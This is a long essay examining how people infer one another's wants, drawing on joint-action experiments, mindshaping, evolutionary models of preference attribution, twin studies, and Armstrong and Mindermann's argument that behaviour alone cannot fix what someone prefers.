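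In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) model readable action as a trade-off between the extra effort of exaggerating a movement and the benefit of having a partner recognise its goal sooner. In their simulation, the exaggerated reach differed most from the ordinary one early on, when ordinary reaches for the two possible goals overlapped, and was close to it again by the end. They report an earlier experiment in which people who knew the goal of a joint task exaggerated their movements, but stopped once their partner was less uncertain. People can also alter their movements to mislead others, as when a footballer feints.

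Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, had pairs of people try to tap targets at the same moment without speaking, when only one of them, the leader, knew where the targets were. According to the review *Joint Action*, leaders in tasks like this exaggerate the height of their movements to help their partners recognise the target. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* describes a study in which pianists playing duets similarly raised their fingers higher when the researchers restricted what they could hear of each other, and stayed precisely in time.

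Observers use such signals, but they agree less about what a movement means when it goes only partway to the goal. In *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (2023), Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues showed 50 people animations of a box sliding at different speeds towards one of two hidden places. People naturally move faster towards distant targets, and participants tended to take a fast slide to mean the further place. When the box slid to a halfway point before going on to its destination, participants varied more in how they interpreted its speed. Further experiments suggested that they could tell the speeds apart but drew different conclusions from them. In *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* (2024), the same researchers again found that people used the speed of a first movement to predict where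 a box would end up.

These experiments are good evidence that people adjust their movements for a partner, but weak evidence that they do so before they share assumptions about how people move. A leader's swing to the left is informative only because the partner expects a more direct reach, so the leader is relying on an assumption about efficient movement that both already share.

### Changing people over years

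The evidence that expectations have longer-lasting effects on people is less direct. Peters describes a 1975 experiment in which Richard Miller and colleagues had some children repeatedly told that they were tidy and others that they should be tidy. The first group littered much less and kept this up. The second group improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as children in a comparison group. This shows that attributing a trait to people can change their behaviour, though the children may have cared more about keeping their good reputation than about having a tidy classroom.

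Adults who are sure of how they see themselves are probably less likely to change to fit other people's expectations. William Swann and Robin Ely found in 1984 that when an observer's expectation conflicted with a person's view of himself, the person tended to confirm the expectation only if the observer was certain of it and he was unsure of his own view. Peters also cites a 2017 review by Lee Jussim, who concluded that self-fulfilling expectations are real and occasionally powerful, but often moderate and short-lived.

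Most of this research measures the effect of one person's expectations on another, whereas norms affect people through everyone they meet. In *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's book, Huebner (2013) gives the example of adults who keep girls away from "boyish" toys and games because of how they expect girls to feel. The girls then have different experiences, which may lead them to see themselves and behave as the adults expected. This account of how expectations shape people over years is plausible, but it is harder to test than the effect of a few weeks of praise for tidiness.

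Communities also appear to shape how people explain behaviour. American and Hindu adults differ more in how much they mention character than young children from the two groups do, and Bosavi adults correct children who remark on someone's feelings. However, these findings concern the people explaining behaviour. Mindshaping makes their judgements more accurate only if it also changes the people they judge.

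### Does shaping require mindreading?

Zawidzki says the main challenge to his view is bootstrapping, the problem of how people could shape one another to meet their expectations before they could reliably read minds. For instance, a mother who scolds her son for lying seems to need to know that he did not believe what he said.

One reply is that a lot of shaping requires only attention to behaviour. A child can copy how her father holds a spoon without knowing why he holds it that way, and customers can send a man to the back of a queue because of where he is standing. Zawidzki's 2013 account also allows for simple forms of mindreading that humans share with other species. The teleological stance, which lets infants attribute goals without attributing beliefs, could be one of these forms. Mindshaping would then build on infants' assumption that agents pursue goals efficiently, rather than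 replace it.

Peters argues that shaping people often depends on reading their minds. We hold someone less firmly to her claim that it will rain if she sounds unconvinced, so we have to notice her doubt. He also argues that an attribution shapes people best when the person making it believes it. If a boy can tell that his mother only wishes he were a gifted pianist, he will expect her to be less disappointed if he isn't than if she believed he was. Peters concludes that neither shaping nor reading comes first, because each depends on the other to work well.

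His second argument shows that a shaper should be confident, but not that she has to be right. The children in the littering experiment became tidier after hearing that they were tidy, and nothing suggests that they were tidier than the others beforehand. A confident misreading may therefore shape someone as well as an accurate reading. So Zawidzki could still be right that accurate attribution came later. The example of the doubtful speaker is a greater problem for him, unless listeners respond only to her hesitant voice and infer nothing about her state of mind.

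Another objection is that mindreading may not require observers to rule out every alternative explanation. The Cognition and Culture post considers a well-known test in which a puppet called Sally leaves a marble in a basket and another puppet moves it to a box while she is away. Someone could have told Sally about the move, but a child can reasonably expect her to look in the basket without ruling this out. The post compares this to trusting one's eyes, which is reasonable if they are reliable, even for someone who doesn't know how they work. This is a good argument that observers need not eliminate every alternative, but it does not explain why their first guesses usually match other people's or why those guesses would be reliable. Mindshaping could help explain both.

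### How could we tell shaping from an inborn theory?

If people agree because they were born with the same theory of how others think, they should agree about unfamiliar behaviour nearly as well as about familiar behaviour. But if they agree because of mindshaping, which teaches people to act in readable ways, agreement should be lower for foreign customs and for things that no norm governs. McGeer makes a similar prediction about how well people understand one another. She points out that looking someone in the eye can express respect, aggression or honesty, depending on the culture. She also says that autistic and non-autistic people find each other about equally hard to understand, which would be surprising if the only problem were that autistic people lacked a theory everyone else has.

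McGeer supports both claims with everyday experience, which an inborn theory could also explain. Gestures may be like words, which people have to learn whatever theory they were born with. Someone who predicts others by imagining what she would do will misjudge anyone who thinks differently, even if no one has shaped either of them.

Other evidence suggests that shaping is only part of the explanation. The Shuar recognised Germans' chases and fights about as well as other Germans did, despite having very different customs. People also understand why a squirrel runs up a tree when a dog barks. McGeer replies that any animal flexible enough to survive must act fairly sensibly on its needs, so we can interpret it by asking what would be rational for it to do. That is reasonable, but it means people can recognise some goals in creatures that no one has taught to be readable.

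Mindshaping may matter more for preferences. A rule based on surveys of the American public predicted patients' treatment choices as well as their relatives did, as we would expect if living in the same society had made people's wishes alike. But people in any society might refuse life-saving treatment if they had no chance of thinking or communicating again. The researchers also didn't compare these choices with preferences that no norm governs.

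A direct test would compare how well people interpret queues and greetings from their own culture, similar behaviour from another culture, and what people do alone at home. But people might do best on their own culture's customs only because they have seen them more often. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a new task and letting members of some groups, but not others, correct one another as they learn it. If outsiders then interpreted the first groups more accurately, mutual correction would have made their members easier to read. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, offers a mathematical model of how people in a network influence one another. The chapter presents the model as a basis for designing laboratory experiments to detect mindshaping and measure its effects.

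## Would natural selection make shared assumptions reliable?

People's assumptions about one another may come true because communities train their members to fit them. They may also have been roughly right to begin with, because people who misread others left fewer descendants. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

- People who read others correctly survived and had children more often than people who did not.
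- Children inherit their parents' way of reading others.
- The assumptions that people inherit therefore tend to be correct.

A similar argument works well for eyesight. Someone who often misjudged the distance to a cliff edge would probably not have lived long enough to raise many children, and a fall soon reveals the mistake. Mistakes about what people want are harder to detect, because people sometimes hide their wants and an observer can predict someone's behaviour for years without finding out whether he was right about hers.

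### Learning preferences in a changing world

Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, ask when it would be advantageous to attribute preferences to others. Their simplest game has two moves. For example, Ada chooses one of two trails, then Ben picks one of the two foods that grow along it, and they share it. One trail has figs and berries, and the other has nuts and roots. Ada likes figs best, then nuts, then roots, and berries least. She should take the fig trail if Ben prefers figs to berries, and the nut trail if he prefers berries.

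A naive player treats every arrangement of four foods as a new problem, and learns what to do only by encountering the same arrangement again. If Ben is equally likely to prefer figs or berries, that player will choose the wrong trail half the time in a new game like this one. But if Ada attributes stable preferences to Ben and has seen him take figs over berries somewhere else, she already knows which trail to choose.

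With ten foods, there are 10,000 possible games (10⁴), because any food can grow in any of the four places, but only 100 ordered pairs of foods to learn about (10 × 10). These pairs include only 45 distinct comparisons, since each comparison appears twice and each food is also paired with itself. Adding a third player would give eight places and 100 million games, but still only 100 pairs for each player's preferences.

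New outcomes keep appearing at a rate the researchers set with a number α. By the time there are Z outcomes, players have played about Z^α rounds.

| Pace of novelty | Rounds played by 10 outcomes | Rounds played by 100 outcomes | Who learns almost everything in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (α = 1.5) | 32 | 1,000 | Nobody |
| Intermediate (α = 3) | 1,000 | 1 million | Players who learn preferences |
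| Slow (α = 5) | 100,000 | 10 billion | Everybody |

With a hundred outcomes, there are 10,000 pairs and 100 million games. At the fast pace, 1,000 rounds are too few to reveal most of the pairs, and the shortfall grows as more outcomes arrive. At the intermediate pace, a million rounds are more than enough to reveal the pairs, but a naive player can meet at most 1 per cent of the games. At the slow pace, she has time to meet nearly all of them. The boundaries between the three cases are at α = 2 and α = 4.

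*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016) adds payoffs and lets the more successful strategies spread. It measures the pace of change by how many games people play between one new outcome and the next, so the boundaries move to 1 and 3. Between those boundaries, players who learn others' preferences and respond in the best way eventually make up almost the whole population, even if learning slightly lowers their payoffs. An earlier model by Dale Stahl gave the opposite result: when players faced the same game over and over, cleverer players could not displace those who had chosen the right move by chance. The clever could die out if cleverness lowered their payoffs. Attributing preferences therefore seems to help only when the world keeps changing, though not too fast.

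People do seem to learn in the way that benefits them. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) study this idea with both theory and experiments in *Applying “theory of mind”*. Summarising an earlier version, Robalino and Robson report that participants in a simplified two-move game clearly learned their opponents' preferences over time but did not learn complete games.

### What Ada does not need to know

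Both models assume that Ben picks the food he prefers and that every player in his position has the same preferences, so whatever Ada learns from one Ben is true of the next. Real people's preferences differ, which makes inferring their goals harder than it is in the models.

Ada can succeed even if she is wrong to assume that Ben chooses what he likes. If every Ben reliably picked whatever he liked least, Ada would see the same choices, call them preferences and take the same trails, and she would eat just as well. Robalino and Robson accept something close to this when they write that it makes no difference what their sophisticated players think, or whether they think at all, as long as they act on the record of past choices. Their results would hold even if Ben's preferences ran in a circle, with figs over nuts, nuts over berries and berries over figs.

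In these models, selection favours Ada for predicting Ben's behaviour, regardless of what she thinks he wants. Selection on Ben doesn't determine what he wants either, because a Ben who wants to live and plans well has as many children as one who wants to starve but reliably does the opposite.

Less extreme misreadings do lead to different predictions. An observer who mistakes a smoker's craving for a settled preference will be surprised when the smoker throws his tobacco in the river. Natural selection could remove such mistakes if they reduced survival or reproduction enough. It may well have improved how people tell ignorance, temptation and preference apart, but only given the assumption that people generally pursue what they want.

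### How much do people inherit?

Twin studies give some evidence that genes affect how well people read others. *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind* reports a study of 119 pairs of three-year-old twins. Scores correlated at 0.66 between identical twins and 0.32 between fraternal twins, who share about half as much genetic variation. Doubling the gap between these correlations gives a rough estimate of 68 per cent for heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. The researchers' fuller calculation gave 67 per cent. They attributed the rest to experiences particular to each child, and none to growing up in the same family.

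The estimates for older children are much lower. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* cites heritability estimates of 15 per cent among 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds and 12 per cent among more than 600 pairs of nine-year-olds. The tests differed between ages, and the study of three-year-olds was by far the smallest, so the true decline in heritability may be less steep.

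All of these figures describe differences between people, whereas the evolutionary argument is about what people have in common. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so twin studies would find little variation for genes to explain. Similarly, if everyone inherited the assumption that others pursue what they want, a twin study could estimate its heritability at zero. Infants' early expectations about efficient movement are therefore more relevant evidence of a shared inheritance, although infants could have learned those too.

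### When a wrong belief does no harm

Natural selection can favour a mistaken judgement if the opposite mistake would do more harm. Suppose one stranger in 20 is hostile. Running away does 1 unit of harm through wasted effort, and staying near a hostile stranger does 100. Staying near a stranger who may or may not be hostile then does 5 units of harm on average, so it is better to run every time. People who ran because they thought every stranger was hostile would do well and agree with one another, even though they would be wrong about 19 strangers out of 20.

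Martie Haselton and David Buss called this idea error management in 2000 and applied it to courtship. They argued that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to have children would have reduced their male ancestors' reproductive success more than a rejection.

However, a person can be cautious without holding a false belief. Someone who knows that only one stranger in 20 is hostile will also run. But suppose the stakes change, so that a person gains 10 units by trading with a peaceful stranger and still loses 100 by meeting a hostile one. Trading now gains 4.5 units on average, which the person with the accurate belief will get and someone who thinks all strangers are hostile will miss. Error management therefore gives more reason to expect false beliefs about motives when people use those beliefs for only one kind of decision.

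Observers also have to deal with people who benefit from being misread. According to Monte and colleagues, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 and 1984 that animals that manipulate others, by deception if necessary, will often have more offspring, and that this favours animals that can detect the deception and work out the deceiver's real goal. Vervet monkeys on the losing side of a fight, for instance, sometimes give the alarm call for a leopard, and the others scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident and found that it worked.

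An evolutionary contest between concealment and detection can leave observers with outdated assumptions. If honest partners smile 80 per cent of the time, cheats smile 20 per cent of the time and the two are equally common, a smiling partner has an 80 per cent chance of being honest. Once cheats learn to smile as often as honest partners, that chance falls to 50 per cent, but observers who rely on the old rule will still be 80 per cent confident. Adults' poor record at spotting lies suggests that concealment has kept up well with detection, at least in speech.

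The Robson models leave this contest out. Each role has a very large population, so one Ben cannot change what the Adas expect by pretending to prefer berries. Robalino and Robson point out that if each role had only one player, that player might gain by misrepresenting his preferences. Human groups were small for most of our history, and people met the same neighbours for years, so this seriously limits what the models can show about our ancestors.

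Even when nobody is hiding anything, people may not have evolved to reason perfectly about others. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated a population playing the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share or let the pot grow. Strategies of reasoning only a limited number of steps ahead flourished under certain conditions, one of which was that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

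### Does helping require knowing what someone wants?

If Ada just wants a good meal, she only needs to predict what Ben will do. But to help him, she also needs to know whether he likes the figs he keeps taking. If she thought he picked them against his will, she might hide them from him, meaning to help. Parents who made this mistake about food would lose children, so caring for relatives should create selection pressure to infer at least some of their wants correctly.

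But that pressure favours giving children what helps them survive and have children of their own, which may not be what they want. A toddler may want to eat a poisonous berry, and parents who take it away will tend to have more grandchildren than parents who let him eat it. When a grown daughter wants to remain childless, parents who understand this gain no evolutionary advantage by helping her. Selection therefore favours parents who accurately judge what their children want only to the extent that satisfying those wants helps the children survive or reproduce, as it mostly does with food, warmth and safety.

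Partners and friends are different because they can leave. Schulz, in *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, points out that people rely on mind-reading for decisions as important as whom to start a family with. If a man keeps giving his wife presents she dislikes, she may stop helping him or leave him, so he has a reason to learn which presents please her, including ones that a parent concerned with her survival would not have chosen.

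Even so, a man who thought she rewarded people for giving her what she hated would learn to choose the same gifts. Helping therefore makes the consequences of ordinary mistakes about wants worse, but it does not rule out the anti-rational reading.

### Learning to read minds like print

If people learn to read others mostly from their culture, we can infer less from natural selection about whether they do it correctly. Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare the skill to reading print. Both recover meaning from signs, depend on dedicated areas of the brain, and have a universal core but vary between cultures. Heyes and Frith think infants are born with mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, while explicit thinking about mental states passes between generations through conversation. Heyes (2020) adds that small genetic changes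 have allowed children to build such skills as they grow up, so newborns are not blank slates.

In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, a 2015 post, Brent Strickland and Pierre Jacob object that reading minds and reading print are very different skills. Writing is about 5,000 years old and many societies have done without it, but nobody has found a society whose healthy adults cannot attribute beliefs and desires. Children also need years of lessons to read print but get none in reading minds. Their main objection is that the theory is circular. A pupil learns from a teacher by recognising that the teacher means to tell her something, so she must be able to read minds before anyone can teach her to.

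In a reply below the post, Heyes cites substantial research linking children's understanding of minds to how adults talk to them about mental states. Parents don't think of this as teaching, but they explain what words like "want" and "think" refer to, and tend to give children easy cases before hard ones. She also doubts that learning from a teacher always requires understanding the teacher's intentions.

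The twin studies do not settle the dispute. Low heritability at ages five and nine is compatible with a large role for learning, but the study of three-year-olds found no effect of growing up in the same home, which one would expect if family conversation mattered. The circularity objection is also stronger against the claim that children learn the whole capacity than against the claim that they learn particular assumptions. A child could be born expecting people to have goals and still learn from her parents that most people are selfish.

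Assumptions learned from other people spread because people repeat them, often for reasons other than their accuracy. Someone may say "everyone has a price", for example, because it sounds worldly and excuses their own behaviour. But people can also correct a mistaken assumption much faster than genetic evolution could. Parents can warn their children about a new telephone fraud within weeks, while a genetic change would take many generations to spread.

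The comparison with print also shows why agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when people infer what someone wants. A community decides what its written words mean, so readers who all agree about a word are right about it. But observers can all agree about what a woman wants for lunch and still be wrong, because their agreement doesn't determine what she wants.

Schulz thinks that neither genes nor culture alone can explain the skill. He argues that a purely genetic adaptation would not easily explain why it varies so much between cultures and goes wrong so often, and that culture alone would not easily explain why every society has it. He proposes that people inherit some expectations, and that stories and social roles narrow down the remaining possibilities. For example, someone who knows that a man is the lead hunter can guess what he is thinking about while others discuss a hunting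 party.

### Familiar needs and new choices

Inherited assumptions should be most reliable about wants that people have had for thousands of generations, have no reason to hide, and are worse off for misjudging in others. Hunger, cold, pain and fear for a child meet all three conditions. A parent who assumes that a crying baby wants something to stop, rather than continue, is relying on an assumption that generations of parents have acted on with good results.

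Shared assumptions should be much less reliable about new things. Attributing preferences helps Ada with new combinations of familiar foods, but knowing how Ben ranks ten foods does not tell her how he will rank an eleventh. She has ten new comparisons to learn, and can learn them only by watching him choose. Robalino and Robson note that evolution could not cope with unrestricted novelty. None of our distant ancestors saw anyone accept or refuse a ventilator, which may help explain why relatives are so often wrong about the treatment a patient would want.

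Natural selection is even less likely to make assumptions about abstract values reliable, because mistakes about them may never harm the observer. A man can work beside a colleague for 30 years, wrongly believing that she cares more about loyalty than fairness, and still raise as many children as someone who understood her.

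## Does agreement show that the assumptions are justified?

A man who has misjudged a colleague's values for 30 years may feel more confident if everyone else in the office agrees with him, but whether he should depends on how they came to agree. There are three main views of what it means when people agree about what someone wants. The first is that they share assumptions that work, as people do when they see or learn a language. The second is that they are all making the same unsupported assumption. The third is that this kind of agreement is part of what it is to want something, so they could not all be wrong.

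### When nine people agree

Suppose nine colleagues each say whether a woman cares more about loyalty or fairness. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all nine repeat an office rumour that is right 70 per cent of the time, they will always agree and still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

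They may also rely on rumours for some questions and judge independently on the rest.

| Questions on which they follow a rumour | All nine agree | Majority is right | Right when all nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 90% | 99.95% |
| One in ten | 14% | 88% | 78% |
| Half | 52% | 80% | 71% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Even if the judges follow a rumour on only one question in ten, most of their unanimous verdicts come from rumours, because independent judges this fallible rarely all agree. An eight-to-one vote would then be better evidence than a unanimous one, because it could only come from independent judgements and would be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

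Nine independent judges would be unanimous on nine questions out of ten only if each were right, or each were wrong, 98.8 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they must share a source of error. We can't tell from their agreement which of these is true, so we need some other standard. For example, researchers learnt how often relatives misjudge patients' wishes by asking the patients, which they could not have learnt by counting how many relatives agreed.

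### The comparison with vision and language

People who think shared assumptions solve the problem in practice can argue as follows:

1. The light that reaches the eye fits many different scenes, and the sentences a child hears fit many different grammars.
2. People still see and learn correctly, because they share biases that favour some hypotheses over others.
3. People also share biases about what others want.
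4. Their judgements about wants are therefore mostly correct too.

However, vision and language succeed for different reasons. Chater and Christiansen (2010), in *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, distinguish learning about the natural world from learning to coordinate with other people. A child learning to catch a ball has to be right about how it moves, whatever other children think. To learn what a nod means, she only has to match the people around her, who use it to mean yes in northern Europe and no in Greece.

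Chater and Christiansen argue that learning to coordinate with other people is much easier than learning how the physical world works. Earlier generations of learners had the same biases and shaped the language to fit them, so a child's first guess is probably the one most people before her made, which makes it right. Children who share a bias about grammar can all be right because they agree, but agreement won't help them catch a ball if they share a mistaken bias about how it flies.

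Judging what a woman wants for lunch is more like catching a ball than learning a language, except that colleagues who misjudge her may never find out. Judging that a man in a queue wants to be served is closer to learning a language, because he stands there partly so that others will see that he wants to be served. Chater and Christiansen say that most of what children learn mixes the two kinds of problem. The comparison with language is therefore a good reason to trust shared assumptions about conventions, and about wants when people soon find out if they have misjudged them, but a poor reason to trust other shared assumptions.

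### The same assumption nine times

The sceptical argument starts from the result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved:

1. Several pairs of planner and reward function fit whatever a person does.
2. Observers who still reach the same verdict must share assumptions that her behaviour cannot establish.
3. They would agree just as often if those assumptions were false.
4. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the assumptions are true.

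Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the first two premises. The conclusion also needs the third, which is not always true. Suppose an assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If people would agree on it 90 per cent of the time when it is right but only 30 per cent when it is wrong, because people usually make different mistakes, their agreement raises its probability to 75 per cent. If they would agree 90 per cent of the time either way, its probability stays at 50 per cent.

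Armstrong's later posts give a reason to accept the third premise. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he points out that nearly everyone thinks that a person who turns red, shouts and punches someone is angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He explains this by saying that people assess one another with the same kind of mental machinery, which each person also uses to assess herself. Onlookers therefore tend to agree with one another and with the person they are judging. If he is right, the woman's own account of her wants is not fully independent of her colleagues' guesses, although she can draw on memories and feelings that they can't observe.

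In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong goes further and says that a person's having certain preferences is a stance, a way of interpreting her that we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively take much the same stance towards themselves and everyone else. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming that it will act accordingly. Armstrong instead uses his stance to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it.

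Armstrong would still use people's views of one another, under a further normative assumption that one human's view of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. He limits this assumption to humans. He had earlier described two imaginary agents whose bids both shift with an irrelevant number, one because it is biased and the other because it prefers to bid that way. He thinks the second agent seems absurd only because we think of it as human.

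### Would the simplest explanation do?

Shared assumptions would have better support if they belonged to the simplest explanation of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann think they do not, because the reasonable explanation seems to be much longer than the degenerate ones. One critic replied that human behaviour is itself complicated, so the shortest way to generate everything a person does might be to write down what she really wants and how she plans. A degenerate explanation would then have to contain all of that and a few more lines.

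The critic also argued that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics. We can describe the history of the universe by its initial conditions and laws, or by an empty beginning and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. Anyone who already has the full history can write the second description with hardly any extra effort, but most people still expect simplicity to favour the real laws.

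Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which they could do with unlimited data and intelligence. But someone who could predict everything the woman does would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes. He also argued that the reasonable explanation has to contain more than her behaviour, because it includes how biased she is in every situation. For example, under that explanation, paying more after seeing a high number is a bias, but paying more for better chocolate is not. He compared the explanation to a compressed file that unpacks into two complicated pictures, which is normally larger than a file that unpacks into one of them.

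The critic thought this assumed the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour already works by combining her wants with her biases, the second picture takes no extra space. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but said it needed support, and that nobody had found a simple way to work out biases from behaviour.

The critic is right that the reasonable explanation could be the shortest even if it is complicated. But nobody has confirmed that it is, so this possibility cannot justify people's assumptions. Even the critic suspected that simplicity would not be enough. The shortest program for human behaviour may have many parts that do not divide neatly into wants and planning.

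Favouring simpler explanations would also do little to rule out the reversed explanation, in which the woman wants the opposite and chooses the plan that serves her wants worst. Suppose the reversed explanation needs two minus signs that make it two bits longer, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. Between the two, the ordinary explanation would then have a probability of 80 per cent. But in a programming language whose basic instruction was "choose the lowest", the ordinary explanation could be the one that needs the minus signs, and its probability would then be 20 per cent.

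### Working out some wants from others

The way a person's wants fit together may also support the assumptions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that we can infer wants from other wants as well as from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that this person does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that almost everyone wants, such as staying healthy.

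In another of his examples, Miriam values a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, so its value to her depends on how much she expects it to reduce her risk. If having flu would be 10 units worse for her than staying well, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 8 per cent, it is worth 1.2 units (10 × 0.12). If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

This helps explain how people can agree about wants they have never seen anyone act on. The explanation works best when everyone's basic wants would lead them to the same choice, as with scorpions. It works less well for the father who values his independence, because his daughter also needs to know how he weighs independence against staying alive.

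The fit between Miriam's wants does not show that we have inferred them correctly, because they would fit together just as well if all her basic wants were reversed. Having flu would then be worth 10 units to her and the vaccination −1.2, and an anti-rational Miriam, who acts against her wants, would still get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx assumes instead, as most people would, that she acts and forms new wants in ways that serve her existing ones.

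### Does successful prediction help?

Observers who think the woman goes to the far café for its soup predict that she will stop going when the soup is off the menu. If she stops, explanations that predicted otherwise lose support. But successful prediction cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, and some pairs of such explanations are much more realistic than the ordinary and reversed accounts of the woman.

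A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives the example of people who drink coffee and do not take heroin. Perhaps they would rather not drink coffee but cannot wake up without it. If they tried heroin, they would be happy and would behave as if they wanted more, so someone could conclude that they want heroin and are making a mistake by avoiding it. With a suitable account of their mistakes, either theory could predict exactly what they do. The first would lead a helper to wean them off coffee, and the second to offer them heroin. Almost everyone would reject the heroin theory, but doing so requires an assumption about which of these people's choices are mistakes.

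Armstrong also explains why prediction can seem to support our assumptions more than it does. He suggests that our goals, our understanding of our own rationality and our expectations about behaviour all evolved together, so we predict people most easily by thinking about what they want. "Thor is angry" is likewise an easy explanation of thunder for humans, though it is much more complex than electromagnetism. Anyone who treats successful prediction as proof of what people want assumes that the explanation humans find easiest to use is also the true one.

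### Is this any worse than other induction?

All induction relies on assumptions that observation cannot prove. Nobody can prove from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet it would be silly to doubt it. A defender of shared assumptions could say the same of beliefs about what people want.

The ordinary and reversed accounts of the woman, however, will never make different predictions, whereas someone who thinks the sun will stop rising next Tuesday will find out that day that he was wrong.

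Physics has ties like this too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could distinguish them and it makes no practical difference which is true. Armstrong argues that preferences are different because two theories of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour but imply that a helper should do very different things.

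Another commenter on the post points out that the choice between the two physical theories could matter to someone who cares about angels. If so, preferences are a special case only because we care about them. People also care whether others feel pain. Behaviour cannot prove that someone is in pain, but hardly anyone waits for proof before helping a person who is screaming.

The comparison with induction therefore cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, but it gives us a reason to choose one anyway. This reason depends on the assumption that we may keep a belief everyone relies on until we have a specific reason to doubt it. The assumption is enough to dismiss the anti-rational woman, but not to settle whether the coffee drinker would rather give up coffee, because many people have specific reasons to doubt that a habit reflects what someone wants.

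### Looking at the mechanism

Two women could behave identically even though their brains work differently. One might compare the cafés every day, while the other follows a habit. Evidence about their brains could therefore separate some explanations that behaviour cannot. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar project for AI systems, which would work out what a system believes and wants from its algorithm, its current state and the relevant facts about its environment.

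But suppose a scan shows that the woman's brain stores a 7 for the far café and a 3 for the near one, and that she goes wherever the number is higher. We would naturally take the numbers to measure how much she likes each café. An observer who thinks she is anti-rational would say they measure how much she dislikes each one. To reject his reading, we have to assume something about what makes a brain state a want, such as that wants guide choices towards the thing wanted, or that satisfying them tends to bring pleasure.

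In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions an algorithm would need to recognise human wants. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", and the algorithm learns the difference between wants, beliefs and biases. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, wants, beliefs and biases are too tangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. He thinks the anchoring bias, for instance, is formally very close to a taste.

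In the pessimistic scenario, the algorithm could not learn what humans want just by reading about it, because writers rely on readers to interpret them as people do. Armstrong gives the example of a claim, attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader considers who wrote this and how people tend to exaggerate, rather than taking it as a precise ranking. An algorithm would need a human theory of mind to do the same, and finding the part of the brain responsible for theory of mind might itself require theory of mind.

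If the optimistic scenario is right, people's agreement may rest on a few assumptions that we could write down and defend one by one, but if the pessimistic scenario is right, it rests on too many for anyone to list.

### Is there anything left to be wrong about?

Some philosophers would say that we should stop looking for a hidden fact that tells us which explanation is right. On this view, called interpretationism, wanting something is closely tied to being interpretable as wanting it. We can put the argument like this:

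1. To want something is to be interpretable as wanting it, by the standards of a practice that people share.
2. Interpreters who follow this practice agree that the woman prefers the far café.
3. She therefore does prefer it, and no further fact could make them all wrong.

The idea has roots in the 1970s, when David Lewis and Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter with no prior knowledge of someone's beliefs, desires or meanings could work them out. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* explains that Lewis started from the physical facts about a man called Karl, while Davidson started from facts about behaviour.

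The first premise may be too permissive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, which says that being interpretable as having a belief is enough to have it, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. Some pure versions seem to imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. The background conditions can exclude thermometers, but philosophers must also justify those conditions.

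Interpretationism handles the case of the anti-rational woman well. If she seeks out the far café, enjoys it and says she likes it, our practice counts her as liking it, and a hatred that could never show in anything she did would not be hatred. But this replaces the normative assumption about the woman with a claim about what wanting is, and observation cannot establish that claim either.

The view gives much less support to the ten colleagues at the office window. They agree that she prefers the far café, but they do not know that she has never noticed the near one is open. Unless interpretationists want to say that she prefers the far café because her colleagues think she does, their second premise has to be about interpreters who know all the relevant facts. Agreement among people who have only seen her walk past does not show that better-informed interpreters would agree.

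There may not always be a single practice to appeal to. For example, Yasawans judge a man's harmful act to be closer to deliberate than North Americans do. An interpretationist could say that one group is misapplying a shared practice, that the two groups have different practices, or that there is no fact about what the man intended. Saying that one group is misapplying the practice requires a standard other than agreement.

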